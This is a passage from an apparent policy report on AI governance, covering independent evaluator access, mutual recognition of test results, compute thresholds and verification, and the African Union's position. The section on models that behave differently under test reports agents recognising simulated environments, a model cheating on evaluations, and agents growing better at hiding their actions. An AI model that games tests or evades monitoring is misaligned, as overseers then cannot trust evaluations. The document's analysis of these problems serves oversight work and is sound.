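Testing an unreleased model is much harder to arrange. In late 2024, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. AISI has continued to follow frontier models closely since then. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that AISI, commenting on Claude Mythos 5's conduct during cyber tests in July 2026, said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But Schwab and colleagues found no British law imposing a duty on providers of general-purpose models, so AISI depends on developers' agreement.

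Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October it gave staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

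OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a newsletter written before the October announcement, argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator but weaker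 reasons to dismiss its work, because six people with internal access can find things that a government without access would miss.

Several changes would reduce the dependence on consent:

- **A legal duty.** The EU can already demand access to models sold in its market. Another large market could write the same power into law, preferably naming the evaluators' rights to publish and to return after an update.
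- **Conditions of purchase.** A health ministry can refuse to buy a model unless evaluators of its choice may test the version it will use. This reaches only the finished product, so it would not reveal an escape during development.
- **Open-weight models.** Nobody needs Moonshot's permission to test a model that anyone can download. Evaluators can also remove its safeguards themselves, as a criminal might, to see what remains.
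- **Protection for evaluators.** Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or the loss of their accounts. A government could protect good-faith testing on its territory by law, although it could not stop a foreign company from closing an account.

A foreign government can cut off evaluators' access to a model even when the developer consents. Washington's June order would have stopped evaluators anywhere from using Anthropic's two suspended models until July. A coalition should therefore regularly evaluate open-weight models too, so that its staff can keep working during a cutoff.

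### What states without frontier laboratories can supply

The UN panel published a brief on AI capacity-building in November. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its findings that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel recommends test sets developed with native speakers. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that the panel also wants governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Many rich countries do not require even basic checks. The brief cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

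Native speakers contribute local knowledge as well as translation. In the second joint test, Canadian reviewers found that some copyright prompts made no sense under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model could supply the poem there without infringing copyright. Reviewers also noticed that models avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a direct "no" can seem rude. A marking scheme built around English refusals could misclassify these polite ones. Kenyan officials are also better placed than Singaporean ones to write a convincing mobile-money fraud scenario.

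Trained evaluators are scarce, which is one reason METR appears on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's. A country can build expertise by having its staff mark answers, then write tasks, then run models and set the scoring rules. Kenya has marked answers and written tasks within the network. By India's AI summit in February 2026, 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and South Africa, had named institutions for a separate capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. These institutions could train evaluators together, but only if they let trainees run the models.

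Useful testing does not always require a large data centre. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for a speech-recognition study. South African researchers tested how well models detect sentiment in local languages using university hardware and rented machines, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues rated only these two teams, which controlled their own designs and resources, as highly independent. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on free credits from AI or cloud companies were rated partially independent at most. This link between resources and independence follows partly from how the study defines independence, and twelve projects are too few for a statistical finding. Funders should still consider that a grant the team controls may be worth more than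 a larger gift of credits that expires.

The host of a bigger shared facility would need enough processors to run large open-weight models, and it would have to keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train on them. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN telecommunications agency report that more than 150 countries have no computing hub for AI. The host's political position could be as valuable as its hardware, because neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to trust the other's verdict on its companies. An institute in a third country could give American and Chinese models the same tasks and publish both sets of results.

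### Recognising one another's results

If ten countries each demand their own test, a developer has to arrange ten. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts a competent test carried out by any of the others. This saves public money and gives the developer a reason to agree to the test. Camelli and de Mooij propose a common framework for evaluating frontier models and templates for mutual recognition as parts of a UN roadmap.

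Chemical regulation offers a working precedent. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and standards of good practice. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. Brazil, India and South Africa have joined although they are not OECD members. AI evaluation could work the same way, with Kenya and South Korea accepting the same measurements of a model but setting different limits on its use.

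In the network's pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. With a pass mark of 92%, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries. When the teams compared their code, they found that they had extracted answers differently and allowed the model different lengths of working. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

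A second difference was harder to remove because it didn't come from a mistake. On a reading test, the American team spent extra time improving its instructions to the model and let it reason step by step. The American team's score was 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. The right approach depends on the purpose of the test. An official worried about skilled attackers needs to know how well the model can perform at its best, while one buying a chatbot for a clinic needs to know how it ordinarily behaves.

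Institutes should therefore hold a trial before they recognize each other's results. Each institute would run the same reference test on the same open-weight model and share its code and logs. The others would accept its later results only if its score fell within an agreed margin. Each institute would also register its methods before every real test, so that it could not adjust them after seeing the outcome. Any institute that rejected another's result would have to publish its reasons.

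### A shared evaluation service

Suppose Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Peru want to know whether AI agents are safe for clinics and payment services. They set up a joint service that works in Kiswahili, Hausa, Bengali and Quechua, with English for comparison. Their rule might read:

| What the rule fixes | The service's answer |
|---|---|
| Risks | Dangerous health advice, payment fraud and leaks of patients' records |
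| Access | The version each ministry would buy, plus downloaded open-weight models |
| Moment | Before purchase, then every three months |
| Evaluator | The members' joint staff, none of whom may own shares in a developer |
| Publication | Results within 30 days, without test questions or unfixed security flaws |
| Consequence | Ministries suspend a model if it acts unsafely in more than 20% of tasks in any language, or does so over ten points more often than in English |

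The consequence needs both limits. A comparison with English alone would approve a model that was equally dangerous in all five languages.

The staff write 400 tasks and adapt them to each language. With 400 tasks, a difference of more than about seven points between two languages is unlikely to be due to chance, so a ten-point limit is reasonable. In each quarterly round, two models attempt every task three times in every language, for a total of 12,000 runs. Two people each spend ten minutes marking one run of every task, and an AI model marks the other two as a check on consistency.

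The costs below are invented. They assume that each employee costs $50,000 and works 1,600 hours a year.

| Item | Annual quantity | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and adapting tasks | 2,400 hours | $75,000 |
| Human review | 5,333 hours | $167,000 |
| Engineers and management | Four people | $200,000 |
| Running and marking | 48,000 runs at $1 each | $48,000 |
| Total | | $490,000 |

Each country would pay about $122,000 a year for a staff of nine. Most of the money would go on people, and only a tenth on using the models. Longer agent tasks could change that split, since at $10 a run the total would rise to about $922,000. According to AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to identify the decision a test will inform, start with light tests and go deeper only where these reveal something. The service could follow this advice by trying 50 tasks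 in each language before paying for all 400.

The members should also settle who controls the work. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and get access to the model directly instead of through the lead institute. They also recommend giving participants written, multi-year terms and the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. Peru could then lead the testing on patients' records and repeat that part at home if the joint service closed.

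This service could not assess whether an unreleased model helps someone design a pathogen. That would take specialist scientists, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation, so the four countries would do better to rely on a recognised result from an institute that has all three.

### Models that behave differently under test

Evaluators assume that a model will behave in use roughly as it did in the test, and that assumption is becoming less reliable. In the third joint test, agents sometimes noticed that their surroundings were simulated. One completed a task to create a fake identity while advising that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Reviewers counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a real customer, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Hatz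 and Andersson Lipcsey cite a more basic failure from June 2026, when METR reported that an OpenAI model had cheated too often for METR to measure its abilities reliably.

Evaluators can look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but this too is getting harder. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do.

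Rules should treat a failed test as stronger evidence than a passed one. If an agent empties a simulated bank account, the danger is clear enough to delay its use, but if it declines, officials learn only that it did so in that test. Officials should let a pass expire when the developer updates the model, compare test results with incident reports from real use, and keep the power to disconnect a system even if it has passed every test.

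## Setting compute rules

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so a compute rule can apply before evaluators have a model whose abilities they can test. Training also needs hardware that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, which gives a government several places to check.

### Why computing power is a target

Officials can count chips because they are physical objects, and almost all the leading ones come from TSMC in Taiwan. Training methods are harder to track because they can be copied in seconds with little trace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100s was running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these, so a rule that treated every data centre as a frontier laboratory would mostly burden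 other companies.

A large training run needs thousands of chips at once. The total number of operations is roughly

number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. A developer that achieves 40% of that speed would need about 32,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Their servers would draw around 40 megawatts, not counting cooling, a load that is hard to hide from an electricity company.

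Compute rules come in four kinds. A threshold gives developers extra duties once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. A reporting rule makes data-centre operators and cloud providers tell an authority about their chips or largest customers. A limit forbids training above a set amount of computation. A shared-access scheme gives people time on processors they could not afford alone. Negotiators should distinguish thresholds from limits, because a government that accepts a duty to report large training runs has not agreed to stop them.

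### The thresholds in force

| | EU AI Act | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this | The model counts as a frontier model |
| Duties | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Publish information about the model at release and report critical safety incidents |
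| Extra duties for the largest companies | None at this threshold | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The state legislature |

The EU's rule is more flexible as well as stricter. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's technology department must recommend any updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but legislators would have to pass them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

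California counts the computation a developer uses for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, toward its threshold. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage.

### How a threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times each year, possibly ten times or more. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

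C₀ / gᵗ

operations after t years. The table starts from California's threshold. Its last column uses the sixfold rate and the same chips and 90-day training run as before.

| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year | H100s needed at the sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
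| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 150 |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would also drop below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. After three years, it would need about $5 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. These figures are rough, partly because some improvements only help in large training runs, so smaller developers may not gain as much.

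Cheaper hardware creates the opposite problem, since ordinary companies will eventually cross any fixed compute threshold. A threshold therefore has to rise over time if it is meant to single out the leading developers, but fall if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability. If legislators don't decide which of these they want, the threshold they set will probably do neither well.

California's compute threshold already misses many models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance benchmarks. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some used considerably less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*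 (2026). The range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ that GCSP suggested as an international reference point would also have missed most of that year's Claude models.

The low figures include reinforcement learning, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law might therefore cover the best Claude models but miss others that are nearly as capable.

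McCandlish also blamed reliance on the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had already reported in September that the state's law did not cover the break-in. McCandlish's explanation is harder to assess than the statement about Claude, because OpenAI trained the models and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training data. Laboratories usually keep their compute totals secret from competitors. A regulator who has to guess whether a model crossed the threshold may be as wrong as Anthropic's observers were.

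### Replacing or supplementing the number

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic considers its own training unusually efficient. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October to a draft federal bill with the same threshold, writing in a post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Lawmakers could address much of that objection with a revenue test like California's, but a small laboratory with a dangerous model would then escape the heaviest duties.

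OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

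Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which now account for much of what models can do. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

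Anthropic would instead combine tests of a model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next model. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal processes would take part. These measures track the danger more directly than a count of operations, but nobody can test a model before training it, so compute is still useful as an early screen. A sensible law would cover a model once it used more than 10²⁵ operations or matched the test scores of a model already covered, whichever happened first.

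Research also uses computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total operations used to develop an improvement from the hardware needed to test it. A better way of splitting work between chips may take few operations to develop but require many chips at once, so a threshold for individual training runs would not cover it.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this finding favours rules restricting research compute. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labour stayed the same, halving compute would slow progress by about 27%, since 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. The true effect might be larger, because AI systems now do some of the research labour and need chips themselves.

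Before imposing a restriction, governments would need to know how much compute goes to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Someone outside the company would have to check them. California might eventually have people who could do this. In November it proposed independent monitors for laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

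### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Many near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, used only slightly more than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

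Even a limit this low would become less effective as training methods improve. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, then in about nine months developers could reach DeepSeek-R1's level with less than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such research is far harder to police because a few people can do some of it on paper, and their proposal relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to police it. Most governments outside the two great powers would have little to inspect, but they would have to decide whether their universities could keep publishing certain papers.

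### Reports from data centres and cloud providers

Cloud providers hold some of the best evidence about frontier training, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long without reading the customer's data. An official can use those two figures to calculate the largest training run the customer could have done. Even at full speed, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days could perform only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold, so the official could leave that customer alone.

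Among larger customers, a company answering millions of users' questions may rent as many chips as one training a model, and their bills might look the same. A customer can also divide its work among providers. If a rule required reports on anyone renting at least 10,000 chips, a developer could avoid being reported by renting 8,000 from each of four providers, although its 32,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Providers should therefore report at a much lower threshold and identify each customer's ultimate owner, so that one office can add up the totals.

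The United States briefly had part of such a system. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large computing clusters to the federal government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. An H100 chip and its share of a server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, so the rule can apply to a site with fewer than 400 of them. The reports omit who uses the chips and for what, but officials can use them to identify which data centres to ask about.

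*Enhancing global AI governance*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that G7 countries help found an international office to collect data on who controls computing power and who can use it. Every country could join and share in running it. A later organisation might manage access, to keep large amounts of compute away from malicious or careless users. This second step would be much more contentious, because a body that can refuse access to processors can also decide which countries get to build AI.

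### How to check compliance

| Method | What it can establish | How someone might evade it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Smuggling, or buying chips before registration starts | Sellers keep records, but an international registry is a proposal |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Refusing the check or tampering with the chip | The basic method works, but compulsory checks are a proposal |
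| Inspection | What equipment is in a building | Using an undeclared building | Ordinary for factories, but international AI inspections are a proposal |
| Workload records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Splitting the work or mislabelling it | Providers have billing records, but sharing them across borders is a proposal |
| Monitoring built into chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Altering the hardware | Still needs development |

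A registry has to list individual chips, because totals are too imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100s are working, based on about 20 million sold and an assumed installation time of three months. The 4 million difference depends on that assumption. A secret cluster of 32,000 chips would be less than 1% of the difference, so an analyst comparing national totals could easily miss it. Registered serial numbers would at least let an inspector ask where a particular chip had gone.

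Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy to another device. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through fibre-optic cable in a millisecond. If a server in Nairobi gets the reply six milliseconds after sending the message, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, though it could still be across the border in Uganda or Tanzania. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing an optional service that would let customers monitor their chips, including their location. An optional check does little to catch owners who lie about where their chips are, though it can help other owners find stolen chips.

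Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring. They would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret developer would need to coordinate many small sites or break the rule openly. To find undeclared sites, they suggest combining sales records with electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

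Much of this depends on training runs being large. In the forum discussion of Kaplan's figures, backslashN worried that efficient training would undermine agreements that rely on watching big clusters, and another commenter thought covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. The decay table supports them, since checks that could reliably find 32,000 chips this year might have to find fewer than 1,000 in two years. Governments should therefore treat a compute agreement as a way to gain time.

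### Hosts, equipment suppliers and countries with little compute

A country that hosts data centres can act without waiting for a treaty. It can refuse a building permit or grid connection unless the operator registers its chips, keeps records of large customers and admits inspectors. Neighbouring hosts should agree on the same conditions, or operators may build across the border instead. The operator's American suppliers might object to sharing customers' names, so a host should settle this before construction starts, while the operator still needs its approval.

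Countries that supply chip-making equipment or memory can restrict those supplies, but they can also use their sales records to check how many AI processors others report. Suppose each processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and South Korean companies ship eight million stacks in a year. Their customers should be able to make about one million processors. If the registry shows only 800,000 new ones, officials have to find out whether the other 200,000 are in stock, were lost in production or left the factory unregistered. South Korea could share the totals confidentially if its companies objected to publishing them. The Netherlands could make a similar but rougher estimate from the number of lithography machines in use.

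A country with little compute can most easily start a registry before any large data centres arrive, when no company has a reason to fight it. Its electricity company would notice a customer using 40 megawatts for a training run. But if efficiency improved sixfold each year, the same run would need only about one megawatt two years later, a load that could pass for a factory's, so the registry should not rely on electricity use alone. The country could also train inspectors or host the international registry's office, which needs secure computers and trusted staff but few AI chips.

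Most countries are in this position. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2025, Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency estimated that AI computing power was concentrated in roughly 30 countries. He also described "compute deserts", areas with no internet connection at all (IGF, *Bridging the Compute Divide*, 2025). A clinic in such an area would get little use from processors in a distant capital.

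### Regional pools of processors

The Bridgetown participants wanted regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, but Xinhua did not mention how large the pools would be, who would host them or any reporting duties. One possible source of money is the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed, according to allAfrica.

Much larger pools are also under discussion. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that Europe and other advanced economies outside the United States and China could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing power, though keeping up would take much more investment. The European Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories on July 30, 2026, but member states are still competing over where to put such centres and who should pay, according to Brookings.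 Countries that want a basic pool for testing and research can start much smaller.

Suppose ten countries share 2,000 H100s. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost roughly $62 million before buildings, networks and electricity. If the chips were busy 70% of the time, the pool would provide about 12 million chip-hours a year. The members could divide them like this:

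| Share of the pool | Chip-hours per member | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Half, guaranteed | About 610,000 | Keep records of what each project does |
| Half, if all ten qualify | About 610,000 | Register large data centres, name an incident contact and answer other members' requests for information |

The guaranteed half equals about 70 chips running all year. This is enough for a health ministry to test open-weight models in local languages or adapt one to its own records, but at the speed assumed earlier it comes to less than 10²⁴ operations. Keeping this half free of wider conditions would also address Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, because a member that fell behind on its reports would lose its extra time but keep its basic access.

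The exchange would work best for duties that cost little. A government with no large data centres can name a contact and start a registry for very little money, so a modest amount of computing time should be worth it. The exchange would work poorly for getting reports from countries that host tens of thousands of chips, because losing a few hundred thousand chip-hours would barely affect them. Those countries would need a different reason to report, such as access to the other members' registry data or a condition in the contracts of the companies that rent from them.

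The pool would need rules of its own. Its 2,000 H100s could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at 70% use, enough to cross the EU's threshold. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a user who took over fewer than half of them for 90 days could train a model that matches one needing 10²⁶ operations today. The host should therefore cap each project's share and keep workload records from the first day. Members could also use the pool to test location checks and inspections on their own chips before asking anyone else to accept them.

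Washington could still delay shipments of new or replacement processors. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy advanced chips jointly and keep a reserve, which would help a pool survive an interruption but not a long embargo. The members should settle in advance whether reporting duties continue if the processors stop arriving. A government that registered its data centres in return for computing time would have good reason to stop reporting once that time ran out.

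## The African Union as a rule-shaping bloc

African countries have about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Addis Ababa think tank Amani Africa. They have almost no frontier training to restrict and no chips to withhold from an American or Chinese developer. But they have about 1.5 billion people and more than a quarter of the votes in the UN General Assembly, which could give African governments some influence over AI rules only if they can agree on what to ask for.

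### How African governments reach a common position

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states and a secretariat, the AU Commission, in Addis Ababa. The Commission's staff and outside experts normally write the first draft of a policy. Ministers responsible for the subject then discuss it in a specialised technical committee, and the members' ambassadors to the AU prepare it for the Executive Council, which is made up of foreign ministers. Heads of state take the most important decisions in the Assembly, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority.

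The AU can adopt some texts without sending them to the Assembly. Communications ministers backed its AI strategy in June 2024, and the Executive Council adopted it a month later. Matters of peace and security can take a shorter route through the 15-member Peace and Security Council, which called for a Common African Position on AI in March 2025. Thirteen months later, in the Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), ministers asked the Commission to finish the position faster. The AU had not announced a completed position by early December 2026.

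The African Union (2026) has scheduled the ambassadors' meeting for December 7–22, the Executive Council for January 27–28, 2027, and the Assembly for January 30–31. A proposal that misses these meetings will probably have to wait for the foreign ministers' mid-year session, which falls after the UN's Global Dialogue in May. The January Assembly is also due to consider an "African foreign policy" that Kenya's president, William Ruto, wants five experts to draft, according to Amani Africa's *Kenya's President Ruto proposes an African foreign policy for repositioning Africa*. If the leaders like the idea, AI would be a good subject to test it on.

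### Votes at the UN and a seat in the G20

AU members hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. (The Sahrawi Republic belongs to the AU but not to the UN.) If every country votes, a simple majority is 97, so a united Africa would need 43 partners to pass a resolution. Important questions require a two-thirds majority, and Africa would need only 11 partners to reach the 65 votes that block one, so African governments can stop a text they dislike much more easily than they can pass one they want.

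African countries do not always vote together. In the UN General Assembly in March 2022, 28 of them voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while most of the others abstained or stayed away. Even a unanimous African vote there would produce only a non-binding resolution.

The AU has also been a permanent member of the G20 since 2023. Under arrangements it set out in April 2026, the AU chair speaks at leaders' summits, and the chairs of its technical committees lead its delegations to ministerial meetings. The minister who chairs the communications committee could therefore help write a position on AI and then present it to the G20. However, AI is not among the six priorities that AU leaders agreed for the union's first years in the G20. The AU chair also passes to a new country every year, so officials have to keep rebuilding their expertise.

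The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, did not invite South Africa and made deregulation one of its themes. Britain takes over in 2027. Jahangir and Hendrix report that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI. The British presidency is the AU's best opportunity in the G20, but any joint text will need American and Chinese consent. The AU is more likely to get common definitions or money for training than compulsory tests.

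### What the AU has adopted on AI

The AU's 2022 Data Policy Framework gives governments common principles for collecting, protecting and sharing data. It can help a health ministry decide whether a company may train a model on patients' records, but it does not address the dangers of a finished model.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) recommends an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence on the subject to study risks to elections, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. It also asks the Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on the "existential risks of AI", so AU policy already touches on frontier safety.

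The AU strategy's most ambitious proposal is an independent ethics board that would review applications from research groups seeking to develop new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. Taken literally, the proposal would cover OpenAI and Moonshot. But the AU has no way to make either company apply, and the strategy does not define "large-scale".

Ministers and officials endorsed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on April 4. The published list of signatories has 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. DR Congo and Tanzania are not on it. The declaration refers to the earlier AI summits in Britain, Seoul and Paris, but its commitments mostly concern skills, data, computing and investment.

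| | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Africa Declaration, 2025 | Peace and Security Council communiqué, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Safety centre, annual conference and ethics board | Scientific panel to study risks and benefits | Regular reports on emerging risks |
| Evaluation | Impact assessments, rewards for finding faults, and independent oversight bodies | No specific duty | No specific duty |
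| Incidents | Public registers of AI systems that list any incidents | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Compute | Better access to processors and data centres | Computing centres in every region and a $60 billion fund | More capacity and an African AI fund |

The strategy's registers are the closest the AU has come to an incident rule. A register would list the AI systems in use in a country, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. That could help a patient whose hospital's chatbot gave bad advice, but it would do little about a model that escaped in California, because that model might not be in use anywhere in Africa. The strategy's recommendations on governance and safety also include no deadline for reports, no test before a frontier model's release and no compute threshold. All three texts describe compute as something Africa needs more of, and none proposes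 limiting it.

Progress has been slow. The AU planned to set up institutions in 2025 and 2026, review the strategy in 2027 and begin its core projects in 2028. By then, developers will have replaced today's models several times. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council was still asking the Commission to speed up the creation of an AI fund and to explore setting up a centre of excellence.

The AU also has several bodies working on overlapping parts of the problem. The Commission's infrastructure department led the strategy, while the Peace and Security Council has its own nine-person advisory group, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. Smart Africa oversees a separate AI council, and the Assembly has named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, warn of fragmented policy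 and call for a single AU framework. The more immediate problem for an outside negotiator is that nobody has settled who represents Africa on frontier models.

### The Cartagena Protocol

African negotiators have influenced rules for a technology that other countries controlled. In the late 1990s, governments negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay formed the Miami Group to seek few restrictions on their exports. The African Group wanted importing countries to have the right to know what was being shipped to them and to refuse it.

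African governments brought their own draft early in the talks. Their lead negotiator, the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, also came to speak for most other developing countries. The talks collapsed in Cartagena in February 1999 but succeeded in Montreal in January 2000.

Under the protocol, an exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment. The importer can require a risk assessment and then refuse the shipment, even if scientists are not certain the organism would cause harm. African negotiators did not get everything they wanted. Bulk grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade, is subject to a lighter procedure. Governments also put off the question of who pays for damage, and an additional protocol on liability entered into force only in 2018.

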